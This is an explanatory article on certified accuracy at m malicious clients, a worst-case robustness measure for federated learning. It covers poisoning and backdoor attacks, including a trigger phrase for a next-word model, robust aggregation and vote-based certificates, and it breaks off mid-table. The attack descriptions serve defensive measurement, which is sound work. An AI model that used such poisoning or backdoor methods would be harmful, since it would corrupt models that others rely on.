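# Certified accuracy at m malicious clients: measuring worst-case robustness in federated learning

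## Federated learning, malicious clients and the need for a worst-case measure

Certified accuracy at m malicious clients (CA@m) measures how well a federated learning system withstands sabotage by some of the participants who help to train it. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its many owners. CA@m is the share of test examples that the system classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no m corrupted participants could change the answer. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) introduced the measure. It requires a proof, though a test would be far easier, because of how federated learning works and how earlier defences have fared.

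### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each participant, or client, keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. The team had phones in mind as clients, because phones hold photographs and typed messages that are too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. A client can also be a hospital, a company or a user account.

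Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the n clients at random and sends them the current model, which amounts to a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen client adjusts those parameters on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure of nudging parameters in whatever direction reduces the error on a small batch of examples. A client may go over its data several times before it reports back. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the model for the next round. If client i holds s_i of the s examples that the participating clients have between them, and returns parameters w_i, the new model is

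w = Σ (s_i / s) · w_i

McMahan and colleagues named this procedure FederatedAveraging, or FedAvg. Later papers usually have each client send the difference between its new parameters and the old ones, which gives the same average. The common starting point matters because averaging neural networks does not always work. When the Google team averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was poor if the models had started from different random parameters, but better than either model if they had started from the same ones.

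The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check whether a client computed its update honestly. It also cannot simply discard unusual updates, because each client's data reflects one user's habits and an honest client may send an unusual update. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems they did not address.

### What a malicious client can do

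A malicious client is one that an attacker controls. It may be a hijacked phone or a fake client simulated on a computer. The attacker can tamper with the client's training data (data poisoning) or send the server arbitrary updates (model poisoning). Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert* that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because training on tampered data produces a tampered model. A guarantee against malicious clients therefore has to allow for arbitrary updates.

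Plain averaging offers no protection against malicious clients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can set any weighted average to whatever value it chooses, as long as every client has nonzero weight. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and the attacker wants the average to equal some vector U. The malicious client sends 10U minus the sum of the other nine updates. The ten updates then add up to 10U, so their average is U. The attacker must know the other updates to do this, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does as part of the worst case.

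An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on test inputs in general. A targeted attack changes the labels the model predicts for chosen inputs and leaves its other predictions alone. If the chosen inputs are those that carry a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, this is called a backdoor attack. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the fraction of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label.

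The number of clients an attacker controls strongly affects how well a backdoor attack works. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, re-examined attacks in which several malicious clients each train on one piece of a trigger. Earlier researchers had attributed the strength of these attacks to splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues kept the trigger whole and varied only the number of attackers. Adding attackers raised the success rate in each of the 30 configurations where they measured it, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers made much less difference once the researchers had tuned both versions equally. Their experiments cover only patch triggers in image classification under FedAvg, but in that setting the results are a good reason to state robustness as a function of m.

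### Robust aggregation and what it proves

The first defence is to replace the average with an aggregation rule that is harder for malicious clients to skew. Researchers call such rules Byzantine-robust, after the term in distributed computing for machines that fail in arbitrary ways. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter across the clients' updates. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

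Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects one whole update. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, and it keeps the update with the smallest total. Krum needs the restriction to near neighbours because, if the server compared each update with all the others, some malicious clients could send very distant updates to shift the centre of all the updates, and one more could place its update exactly at the shifted centre and be selected. The proof for Krum requires 2m + 2 < n.

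Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give a current form of the guarantee behind these rules. Let S be the set of honest clients, x_i their updates, x̄ the average of those updates and F the server's output. A rule is robust if there is a finite number κ such that, whatever the malicious clients send,

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖x_i − x̄‖², with the sum over the clients in S.

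The output stays near the honest average, where "near" is relative to how much the honest updates differ from one another. No rule can achieve a κ below m/(n − 2m), which is one third when 20 of 100 clients are malicious. For MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues put the best possible κ between about 1.3 and 4.4 with the same numbers of clients, if the server averages 80 updates. A finite κ also guarantees that training converges to a model that suits the honest clients, with a loss of quality that grows at most in proportion to κ.

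The bound applies to the distance between lists of parameters. A predicted label depends on those parameters through many nonlinear steps, and a slight shift may change the label of a test example near the border between two labels. The bound does not identify these examples. Cao and colleagues started from this problem in 2021. Robust aggregation limits how much the model changes, but it cannot guarantee that any particular test example keeps its label. The bound also loosens as honest clients become more varied, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

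### Why surviving known attacks is weak evidence

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studied malicious clients that never communicate with one another and do not know which defence the server runs. Each one shifts its update in a harmful direction while staying within the normal variation between updates. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack substantially reduced accuracy under most of the robust rules and defences tested, often by more than earlier attacks did.

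The variation between attacks is as informative as the success of the new one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, one model trained with trimmed mean reached 80.4% accuracy without an attack. Mouri and colleagues tried eight attacks on it with a fifth of the clients malicious. The mildest lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points and the harshest by 52.4. A team that had run only the mildest attack would have reported an accuracy of about 72%, when the true worst case was 28% or lower. The harshest was an older attack that its designers had tailored to the aggregation rule.

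Worst-case accuracy at m malicious clients is the lowest accuracy those clients can cause with any strategy available to them. An experiment tests only a few known attacks, so the lowest accuracy it measures is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a new attack may lower that bound.

This applies even to defences with a good record. In FLTrust, the server compares each client's update with one it computes from its own small trusted dataset. FLTrust mostly held up in tests by Mouri and colleagues, where none of the seven attacks lowered accuracy by more than about 12 points. They object that a server in federated learning is not supposed to hold such data. Seven attacks are also a small sample of what a client can send.

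Backdoor tests have a similar weakness, because a defence that passes a test with the full trigger may still leave pieces of the trigger working. Lian and colleagues found that in models poisoned with pieces of a trigger, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models poisoned with the whole trigger.

### Certificates, from pixels to clients

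A certificate is a proof, for one test example, that the predicted label cannot change under any attack in a stated class. The class has a size limit, such as the amount of change to an image, the number of poisoned training examples or the number of malicious clients. The proof also covers attacks in the class that nobody has invented yet. The certified label may still be wrong, so certified accuracy at a given size counts only the test examples that the system labels correctly and whose certificates hold up to at least that size.

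Most certification methods are conservative, meaning they may fail to certify an example even when no attack could change the model's prediction on it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, which lies between that bound and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

The measure took shape in research on a different threat, in which the attacker leaves training alone and makes small changes to the test image. There too, stronger attacks had broken many defences that once looked sound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked with a method that adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times over, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability p_A under that noise, and the runner-up has probability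 p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image of Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64. They defined certified test set accuracy at radius r as the fraction of the test set that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. A change of length 1 could alter a single pixel by its full range of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

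In 2020 two groups applied the idea to poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each example to a part based only on its content. They trained a separate model on each part and had the models vote. Inserting or deleting an example affects one part and so changes at most one vote, which means a clear majority withstands a certain number of such changes. With 1,200 parts on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, they certified at least half of the test images against 448 insertions or deletions, with an ordinary accuracy of 95.85%. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, the best comparable figure was nine. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

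Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead used bagging, an old technique that trains models on random samples of the training set. They trained 1,000 models on MNIST, each on 100 randomly drawn examples. If an attacker has altered 100 of the 60,000 training examples, a given sample has a (1 − 100/60,000)^100, or about 85%, chance of containing none of them, so most models are trained only on unaltered examples. Jia and colleagues adapted Cohen and colleagues' definition of certified accuracy, replacing the radius with the number of poisoned examples, r, and obtained 91.1% at r = 100. Three earlier certified defences scored zero at r = 100 on an easier version of the task with only two digits.

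A certificate against a limited number of poisoned training examples does not carry over directly to federated learning, because a malicious client is not limited to the examples it was given. Suppose 1,000 clients share the MNIST training set equally, so that each holds 60 images. A certificate against 100 poisoned examples would cover one malicious client if it poisoned only those 60. But the client can also invent thousands more, and the server has no way to count them. It can even skip training and send an update that no modest set of examples would have produced. Cao and colleagues observe in *FLCert* that one such client is enough to break the assumption behind these certificates.

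In 2021, Cao, Jia and Gong responded by bounding the number of malicious clients instead of the number of malicious examples. They trained many models, each on a small random group of clients, and combined their predictions by vote. On MNIST, they reported a certified accuracy of 88% when 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious. That figure holds regardless of how many examples those clients invent or what updates they send.

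## How certified accuracy at m malicious clients is defined

CA@m is based on the certified security level m* of each test example. This is the largest number of malicious clients that provably cannot change the system's prediction on that example.

### The certified security level of one example

Let C be the n clients when all of them are honest, and let C′ be the same clients after an attacker has taken over some of them. Write h(C, x) for the label that the system predicts for a test example x after training on C. A certificate for x at level m is a proof that

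h(C′, x) = h(C, x) for every C′ with at most m malicious clients

and m* is the largest m for which the proof goes through. The words "for every C′" cover every choice of which clients the attacker controls and everything those clients might send, so the server does not need to know who they are. At m = 0 the statement is trivially true, because C′ is then the same as C.

The level m* varies between examples. In the voting systems that Cao and colleagues introduced, it depends on how clearly the winning label beats the runner-up, so a plain handwritten 1 may have a high m* while a 4 that resembles a 9 has an m* of zero. *FLCert* describes m* as the maximum number of malicious clients the system can tolerate without changing its answer. That slightly overstates how exact m* is, because certificates are usually conservative. An example with an m* of 2 might survive any attack by five clients.

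The definition also requires h(C, x) to be one fixed label. Training normally involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two honest runs can give different answers for the same image. It is then unclear what it would mean for an attacker to have changed the answer. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires training to be reproducible. *FLCert* meets this requirement by fixing the seed of the random number generator, so that the same honest clients always produce the same model. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies training that adds random noise on purpose, and defines the prediction as the label with the highest average confidence over all the random outcomes of training. This label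 is fixed even though each trained model is random.

### From single examples to a test set

Suppose the test set has d examples. Example t has the true label y_t, the predicted label ŷ_t and the certified security level m*_t. Let 1[·] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

CA@m = (1/d) · Σ 1[ŷ_t = y_t] · 1[m*_t ≥ m], with the sum over all d examples.

An example counts toward the total only if it passes both tests. Some procedures abstain, meaning that they output no label, when the votes do not produce a clear enough winner. An abstention fails the correctness test, so the example does not count at any m, including m = 0.

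The following table gives ten invented results for a system that reads handwritten digits.

| Example | True label | Predicted label | m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | abstains | none |

The prediction for Example 8 is certified for up to three malicious clients, but it is wrong, so the example doesn't count at any m. The prediction for Example 7 is correct but isn't certified for even one malicious client, so the example counts only at m = 0. Going through the table once for each m gives the full curve.

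| m | Examples that count | CA@m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 7 | 70% |
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% |

CA@m is zero from m = 5 onwards. CA@0 is the share of correct answers when every client is honest, but its relation to ordinary accuracy is less simple when a procedure can abstain.

### What follows from the formula

The curve never rises as m increases, because any example whose m* is at least m + 1 also has an m* of at least m. The drop from CA@m to CA@(m + 1) equals the share of examples that are correct and have an m* of m. In the table, the curve falls 20 percentage points between m = 2 and m = 3 because examples 4 and 5 both have an m* of 2. Readers can therefore recover the whole distribution of certified security levels among the correct answers from a published curve.

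The denominator is always the full test set. At m = 3, three of the seven correct examples still count. That is 43% of the correct examples, but CA@3 is 30%, which is the 70% accuracy multiplied by 3/7. A low value at some m may therefore come from poor accuracy, weak certificates or both, and comparing it with CA@0 helps to separate these causes.

The formula also shows why CA@m is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If an example counts towards CA@m, the honest system labels it correctly, and the certificate guarantees that no attack by at most m clients can change that label. The attacked system therefore gets all of these examples right, so its accuracy on the test set is at least CA@m. With two malicious clients, the system in the table must get examples 1 to 5 right. It must also get example 8 wrong, because the certificate guarantees that the incorrect label won't change either.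 The other four examples could be right or wrong, so accuracy under attack is between 50% and 90%.

This bound concerns the d examples in the test set. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, define the measure for new inputs as well. They work with systems in which each client belongs to one group and each group's model casts one vote. A malicious client can then take at most one vote from the true label and give it to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. If Δ(x) is the number of votes for the true label minus the votes for its strongest rival, with a correction for ties, their definition is

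CA(m) = the probability that Δ(x) ≥ 2m

for an example drawn at random from the data distribution. There is no separate test of correctness because Δ(x) is negative whenever the true label loses the vote. Nakada and colleagues estimate this probability by the share of a test set that meets the condition, which brings the definition back to the formula above. The estimate carries over to new inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the test set.

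### The order of the quantifiers

A CA@2 of 50% means that one particular half of the test set remains correct whatever two malicious clients do. This is stronger than saying that half of the examples remain correct after every attack by two clients, which would allow a different half each time. The stronger meaning holds because each certificate covers all attacks on its own example, so the set of protected examples is fixed before the attacker chooses anything.

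The strong reading has a price. Worst-case accuracy allows the attacker one attack, which must serve for the whole test set. CA@m in effect allows a fresh attack for each example. In symbols, with every minimum taken over all C′ with at most m malicious clients,

CA@m ≤ (1/d) · Σ min 1[h(C′, x_t) = y_t] ≤ min (1/d) · Σ 1[h(C′, x_t) = y_t].

The quantity on the right is worst-case accuracy. The first inequality is needed because the proof method may fail to certify some examples that are in fact robust. The second would be needed even if every robust example were certified, because an attack that causes an error on one example may not cause an error on another.

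Examples 4 and 5 in the table show how this happens. Both have an m* of 2, so neither counts at m = 3. Suppose clients A, B and C together can change the answer on example 4, clients D, E and F can change it on example 5, and no three clients can change both. Any attack by three clients then leaves at least one of the two correct. Examples 1 to 3 also stay correct, so worst-case accuracy is at least four out of ten, or 40%, although CA@3 is 30%. Chen and colleagues, who studied voting among models trained on poisoned data, found that counting certificates one example at a time often greatly underestimates the accuracy that remains under a single attack.

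### Certified rate

Some papers also report a certified rate, which leaves out the test of correctness. *CRFL* (2021), which presents a defence against backdoor attacks, gives both measures side by side. Its certificates are stated in terms of how much the attackers alter their training data, but the same idea works for a number of clients:

certified rate at m = (1/d) · Σ 1[m*_t ≥ m]

For the ten examples, the certified rate is 90% at m = 0, then 70%, 60%, 40% and 10%. The rate is higher than CA@m up to m = 3 because it includes example 8, and at m = 0 it also includes example 9. These figures count the abstention as not certified. *CRFL* instead gives an abstention a radius of zero, so its certified rate at m = 0 is always 100%.

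The certified rate measures how stable the predictions are, not whether they are correct. A program that ignores its training and answers "0" for every image has a certified rate of 100% at any m, since no client can influence it, but its CA@m on ten equally common digits is 10%. *CRFL* reports a milder case on MNIST, where adding more noise during training raised the certified rate at every radius, but certified accuracy was low at large radii. If only the certified rate were reported, the noisiest model could look like the best one.

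### Test sets for backdoor attacks

A certificate applies to one exact input, so a certificate for a clean photograph does not cover the same photograph with a backdoor trigger in the corner. For backdoor attacks, *FLCert* (Cao et al.) therefore adds the trigger to every test example and keeps the true label. The formula for CA@m stays the same, but an example now counts if the honestly trained system labels it correctly despite the trigger and no set of m malicious clients can change that label.

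For images, the trigger was a small pattern of pixels. For next-word prediction on Reddit posts, it was the phrase "pasta from Astoria is", which the attacker wanted the model to complete with "delicious". The curves for triggered and ordinary test examples were similar. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the triggers, which have to be small to escape notice and so have little effect on a model that has never learned to respond to them. A large trigger that covered part of a digit would lower the curve for triggered examples even with no malicious clients (m = 0). The result applies only to the trigger used in the test set, because a different trigger would produce different inputs, each with its own certificate.

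Papers differ in which test set they use. Xie and colleagues note that their theory allows either kind, and they use clean examples because several of the attacks they consider, such as flipping labels in the training data, do not alter test inputs. *RAB* (2020), which concerns another certified defence against backdoors, uses only triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded against an undefended model. The undefended model therefore scores 0% on this set, and the certified accuracy is a share of only the hardest cases. That percentage is not comparable with one computed on a full test set.

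### What a zero means

A CA@m of zero means that no test example is both correctly classified and certified at level m. Whether an attack could do any damage depends on why CA@m is zero.

Plain FedAvg has a CA@1 of zero because one malicious client can choose the final model. Cao and colleagues assume that every client takes part in every round, so in the last round the client can use the attack that Blanchard and colleagues described. It could choose a model that always answers "3", which changes the prediction for every image the honest model does not label as a 3. For the other images, it could choose a model that always answers "5". No example can therefore have an m* of 1 or more. The model that always answers "3" would still label the true threes correctly, about a tenth of a balanced test set, but these don't count towards CA@1 because each example is evaluated against its own worst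 attack.

When Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody had a certificate for the predictions of robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the median. They left these rules out of their comparison because it was unknown whether the rules' certified accuracy was above zero for any m > 0. Writing "0" would be defensible as a lower bound, since accuracy cannot be negative, but "unknown" is better because readers would probably take "0" as a sign that the rules fail. A new proof can also supply a value for systems that already exist. Xie and colleagues derived a certificate that applies to any federated training that meets a certain standard of privacy, including training that produces one shared model. On a two-digit version of MNIST with 200 clients, it certified some predictions against up to about four malicious clients.

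A zero can also occur because a certificate was designed for a different threat from the one in CA@m. *FLCert* gives the *CRFL* defence a certified accuracy of zero at m = 1, although the *CRFL* paper reports positive certified accuracy. The *CRFL* certificate assumes a particular backdoor attack with a limited change to the training data, and a malicious client can exceed that limit. This argument shows that the proof does not cover all the attacks CA@m allows. It is weaker evidence of vulnerability than the argument about FedAvg, which supplies an attack.

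Finally, the server may have trained too few models. One version of *FLCert* samples groups of clients at random and has to estimate the vote over all possible groups. On activity data from the smartphones of 30 people, it could not certify any prediction against even one malicious client with 15 models. With 500 models and the same group size, certified accuracy was still above zero when eight of the 30 clients were malicious.

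## Exact certificates from votes among groups of clients

The certified security level m* of a test example is easy to compute when the prediction is a vote among many models and each client can influence only some of them. Cao and colleagues describe two such systems in *FLCert*. In both, the server trains a group model on each of N groups of clients and outputs the label with the most votes.

FLCert-D (D for deterministic) places each client in exactly one group. FLCert-P (P for probabilistic) samples groups of k clients from all possible groups of that size, so a client usually belongs to several. When n and k are small, the server can train a model for every possible group instead of a sample, and FLCert-P's certificates are then exact too.

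Both exact certificates come from counting the votes that m malicious clients could change and checking whether the winner's lead would survive.

### Disjoint groups

Suppose the system predicts label y for a test example when every client is honest. Let n_y be the number of votes for y and n_z the number for the runner-up z.

If m clients turn malicious, at least N − m groups still contain only honest clients, because each client belongs to one group. Those groups train as before and cast the same votes. The remaining groups, at most m, could vote for any label.

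The worst thing a group can do is to switch its vote from y to z, which narrows the gap between them by two. A switch from y to some third label narrows it by only one, and a group that already votes for z has no further damage to do. After the attack, therefore,

votes for y ≥ n_y − m and votes for z ≤ n_z + m.

No other rival can end up with more than n_z + m votes either, because none started with more votes than z. So label y is safe whenever n_y − m is greater than n_z + m.

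If the two numbers are equal, the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties. Every label has a number, called its class index, and FLCert-D gives a tie to the label with the smaller index. Let [z < y] equal 1 if z has the smaller index and 0 if y does. Solving for m gives

m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − [z < y]) / 2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Levine and Feizi had already proved the same formula for poisoned training examples, with parts of a training set in place of groups of clients.

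Suppose that N = 20 and that 14 group models classify an image as a 3, four as an 8 and two as a 5. The top two labels are 10 votes apart, and 3 wins a tie with 8 because it has the smaller index, so m* is ⌊10/2⌋ = 5. Five malicious clients can at worst force a 9–9 tie, while six could make 3 lose by 8 votes to 10. If the votes for 3 and 8 were swapped, 3 would still win a tie, so m* would be ⌊9/2⌋ = 4. The label 5 does not affect m* in either case because it starts further behind.

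The tie rule matters only when the gap is even. With votes of 14, 5 and 1, the gap is 9 and m* is 4 whichever label has the smaller index. When several labels share second place, z must be the one with the smallest index. If label 5 has 12 votes and labels 2 and 7 have four each, z is 2. Four malicious clients could bring labels 2 and 5 level at 8 votes each, and label 2 would win the tie, so m* is 3. Using 7 as z would incorrectly give 4.

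Any fixed tie rule works. If the system broke ties at random, y could lose any tie, so every tie would have to count as a loss, and m* in the example with 14, 4 and 2 votes would be 4 in both cases.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the m malicious clients are all in different groups and all of those groups voted for y. An attacker who takes over clients at random will usually do less well. When Nakada and colleagues hashed 100 clients into 20 groups, ten malicious clients fell into 8.7 different groups on average. The certificate still has to allow for ten malicious groups, because the attacker might pick clients from separate groups.

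### Conditions for a valid certificate

The derivation assumes that a group with no malicious clients casts the same vote whether or not there is an attack elsewhere. Several design choices can make this assumption false, and the certificate is then invalid even if the arithmetic is right.

Malicious clients must not be able to move between groups during training, which would let them corrupt several groups, or push honest clients into different groups. FLCert-D assigns groups by hashing each client's user ID, which the client receives at registration and cannot change. The attacker may know the groups, or even choose which ones to enter, because the formula already allows for the worst placement. Opening extra accounts doesn't help the attacker either, since each one counts as another malicious client.

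Suppose the server ranked clients by the amount of data they report and cut the ranking into N equal blocks. A malicious client at the bottom could report an enormous dataset and jump to the top. Every other client would then move down one place, which would push one client across each boundary between blocks and change the membership of all N groups. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem for training examples because their hash depends only on the example itself.

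The system of Nakada and colleagues does not fully meet this condition. The server groups clients by their data, which it infers from a model update that each client sends before the grouping. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could manipulate this update to influence its own placement. A false update might also change the placement of honest clients, because the server analyses all the updates together. The certificates use groups formed while every client is honest, so they cover attacks that begin after the grouping but not attacks on the grouping itself.

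Training must also be reproducible, so Cao and colleagues fix the random seed, and in their experiments they gave every group the same one. Levine and Feizi gave each model its own fixed seed, which made the models' outputs less alike and improved the accuracy of the vote. They also sorted the training examples first, so that the order in which the computer read them made no difference.

Small differences in training can change votes. Nakada and colleagues compared two grouping methods in the extreme case where both put each of the 100 clients in its own group, so the results should have been identical. On MNIST, the areas under the two curves of certified accuracy were 21.37 and 19.00, a difference they attribute to the order of training.

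Finally, the groups must not share anything that a malicious client can affect. Levine and Feizi found a small example in code they had built on, which rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set, even when a model was meant to learn from only one part. One poisoned image could have shifted the constants for every model, so Levine and Feizi computed them separately for each part. In federated learning, a starting model trained by all the clients would cause the same problem on a larger scale, as would a rule that stopped training in every group once the accuracy reported by all clients levelled off. Nakada and colleagues avoid such a rule by stopping each group according to the accuracy that its own clients report.

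Groups can safely share anything the attacker cannot affect. For example, they could all start from a public model trained beforehand on other data. In one variant of their method, Levine and Feizi let all the models use features learned from the full set of images without labels, which is valid because that variant defends only against attackers who change labels.

The proof makes no assumptions about how the clients' data differ or how a group combines its updates. Groups can use FedAvg, the median or Krum, and different groups can use different rules. The choice of rule affects the certificate only by changing the votes. If a group of 50 clients uses trimmed mean and one client is malicious, the proof still treats the whole group as compromised, although trimmed mean might well have limited the damage.

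### Every possible group of k clients

Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k clients out of n. The server trains one model for each choice, so N = C(n, k). The label probability p_y is the fraction of these models that predict y, and p_z is the fraction that predict the runner-up z.

After m clients turn malicious, a model is unaffected only if all k of its clients come from the n − m honest ones. The unaffected fraction is

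R(m) = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

and the attacker may control the other 1 − R(m). In the worst case, every model under the attacker's control used to vote for y and now votes for z. That lowers p_y by 1 − R(m) and raises p_z by the same amount, so the label is safe as long as

p_y − p_z > 2 − 2R(m).

The certified security level is the largest m that satisfies this inequality.

With ten clients and groups of two, there are 45 models. The table shows how many of them the attacker can influence and how large a lead the winning label needs.

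| m | Models with only honest clients | Models with a malicious client | Lead needed, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9 | more than 18 |
| 2 | 28 | 17 | more than 34 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | more than 48 |

A vote of 40 to 5 has a lead of 35, which is just enough for m* = 2, since two malicious clients could at worst make it 23 to 22. A vote of 36 to 9 has a lead of 27, so m* is 1, since two malicious clients could make it 19 to 26. No vote can certify m = 3, because the lead would have to exceed the total number of models.

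The inequality is strict because FLCert-P breaks ties at random, so a tie counts as a failure. If the votes are 39, 5 and 1, the lead is exactly 34. Two malicious clients could force a tie at 22 votes each, so m* is 1. With exact counts and a fixed tie rule, the server could certify m = 2 when the rule breaks the tie in favour of y.

Training must still be reproducible, and the groups must not share anything the attacker can affect. The attacker cannot manipulate the grouping, because every possible group of k clients gets a model.

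Overlapping groups have an advantage over disjoint groups of the same size. If the server divided the ten clients into five disjoint pairs, each malicious client could corrupt one of the five models, or 20%. With all 45 pairs, the first malicious client can corrupt nine models, also 20%, but the second adds only eight because the two share one model. An attacker can avoid this overlap with disjoint groups by choosing clients from different groups, but not when every pair has a model. For the same k and the same vote shares, the lead needed is therefore the same at m = 1, apart from ties, and smaller with all subsets from m = 2 onwards.

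### What "tight" means

Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that the level for all subsets is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from the label probabilities without assuming something about the training algorithm. For any set of more than m* malicious clients, some training algorithm produces the given label probabilities when every client is honest but allows those clients to change the winner or force a tie.

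They prove this by constructing the algorithm. The vote of 36 to 9 certifies m = 1, so the example uses two malicious clients, A and B, who together help train 17 of the 45 models. Under one possible training algorithm, all 17 vote for y while A and B are honest and for z once they attack. The other 28 models vote 19 for y and nine for z in both cases. The result is then 36 to 9 without the attack and 19 to 26 with it, so no valid proof based only on the vote of 36 to 9 can certify m = 2. The general proof applies the same idea in four cases, which depend on m and on how the label probabilities compare with the fraction of models the attacker can reach.

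A real system may still be robust to m* + 1 malicious clients. The theorem's proof constructs an algorithm only to show that the vote totals are compatible with failure, and the algorithm actually in use may be much harder to attack. If the groups used an aggregation rule that provably withstood one malicious client, the server would no longer have to count every group with a malicious client as lost. Cao and colleagues suggest using the internal structure of the training algorithm in this way to obtain larger certificates.

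The server can also obtain larger certificates without knowing the algorithm if it uses more than the vote totals. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) does this for poisoned training data. It uses each piece of the training set to train several models, and its certificate takes account of how each of those models voted. Corrupting a model narrows the winning label's lead over a rival by two votes if the model had voted for the winner, by one if it had voted for a third label, and by none if it had already voted for the rival. Compared with giving each model a disjoint part of the data, this method raised the share of test images that could be certified by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a set of German traffic signs, with no change in ordinary accuracy.

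The idea carries over to groups of clients. Call the ten clients A to J, and suppose the models for the 45 pairs vote 38 to 7 for label y over z. The lead is 31, so the totals certify only m = 1. But suppose the server also knows that the seven votes for z come from the pairs AB, AC, AD, EF, EG, HI and HJ. Whichever two clients are malicious, at least two of these seven pairs include one or both of them. The two clients can reach 17 models, so they can switch at most 15 from y to z. The worst result is 23 to 22, so the label is safe at m = 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a different arrangement of the same 38 and 7 votes would not be safe.

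Checking every set of m clients this way is practical only when n or m is small. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the damage each piece of data could do by itself and add up the largest values. This may count a shared model twice, but the bound is still valid.

For disjoint groups, the formula cannot be improved without assumptions. Suppose the attacker controls m* + 1 clients, each in a different group that voted for y. If the attacker makes all of those groups vote for z, y no longer wins. When the groups use FedAvg, the attack that Blanchard and colleagues described can do this, because it lets each malicious client dictate its group's final model. The certificate is then exact, because m* malicious clients can never change the label and m* + 1 well-placed ones can. This holds even if the server knows which groups voted for which label, since the attacker would pick clients from the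 groups that voted for y.

### The largest level any example can reach

Even a unanimous vote among N disjoint groups, with n_y = N and n_z = 0, has a limited certified level m*. If N is odd, the limit is (N − 1)/2 for every label. If N is even, it is N/2 for the label with the smallest index, which wins ties, and N/2 − 1 for all the others. In a system with 20 groups that reads digits, only images of a 0 can reach m = 10, so CA@10 cannot exceed the share of zeros in the test set, about a tenth.

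The limit of half the groups also appears outside classification. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) applies hashed, disjoint groups to models that choose actions. When actions are continuous, the server takes a kind of median of the groups' choices. An attack can shift this median by only a bounded distance if there are fewer malicious participants than half the number of groups.

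With all subsets, a unanimous vote has p_y − p_z = 1, so the condition becomes R(m) > 1/2. The ceiling on m is therefore the largest value for which more than half of the models are trained only by honest clients.

This explains why certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious clients in the first published results. In that 2021 work, Cao and colleagues used activity data from 30 smartphone users and trained a model on each of the 435 possible pairs of users. With eight malicious clients, C(22, 2) = 231 models (53.1%) contain only honest clients. With nine, the number falls to C(21, 2) = 210 (48.3%). The ceiling is therefore 8, and better models could not have certified a single example at m = 9. Even at m = 8, an example needs a lead of at least 409 votes out of 435. If the server divided the same 30 clients into 15 disjoint pairs, the ceiling would be 7.

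The following table gives the ceilings for 1,000 clients. In the columns for disjoint groups, N is 1,000/k.

| Clients per group (k) | Disjoint groups: models | Disjoint groups: ceiling | All subsets: models | All subsets: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 499 or 500 | 1,000 | 499 |
| 2 | 500 | 249 or 250 | 499,500 | 292 |
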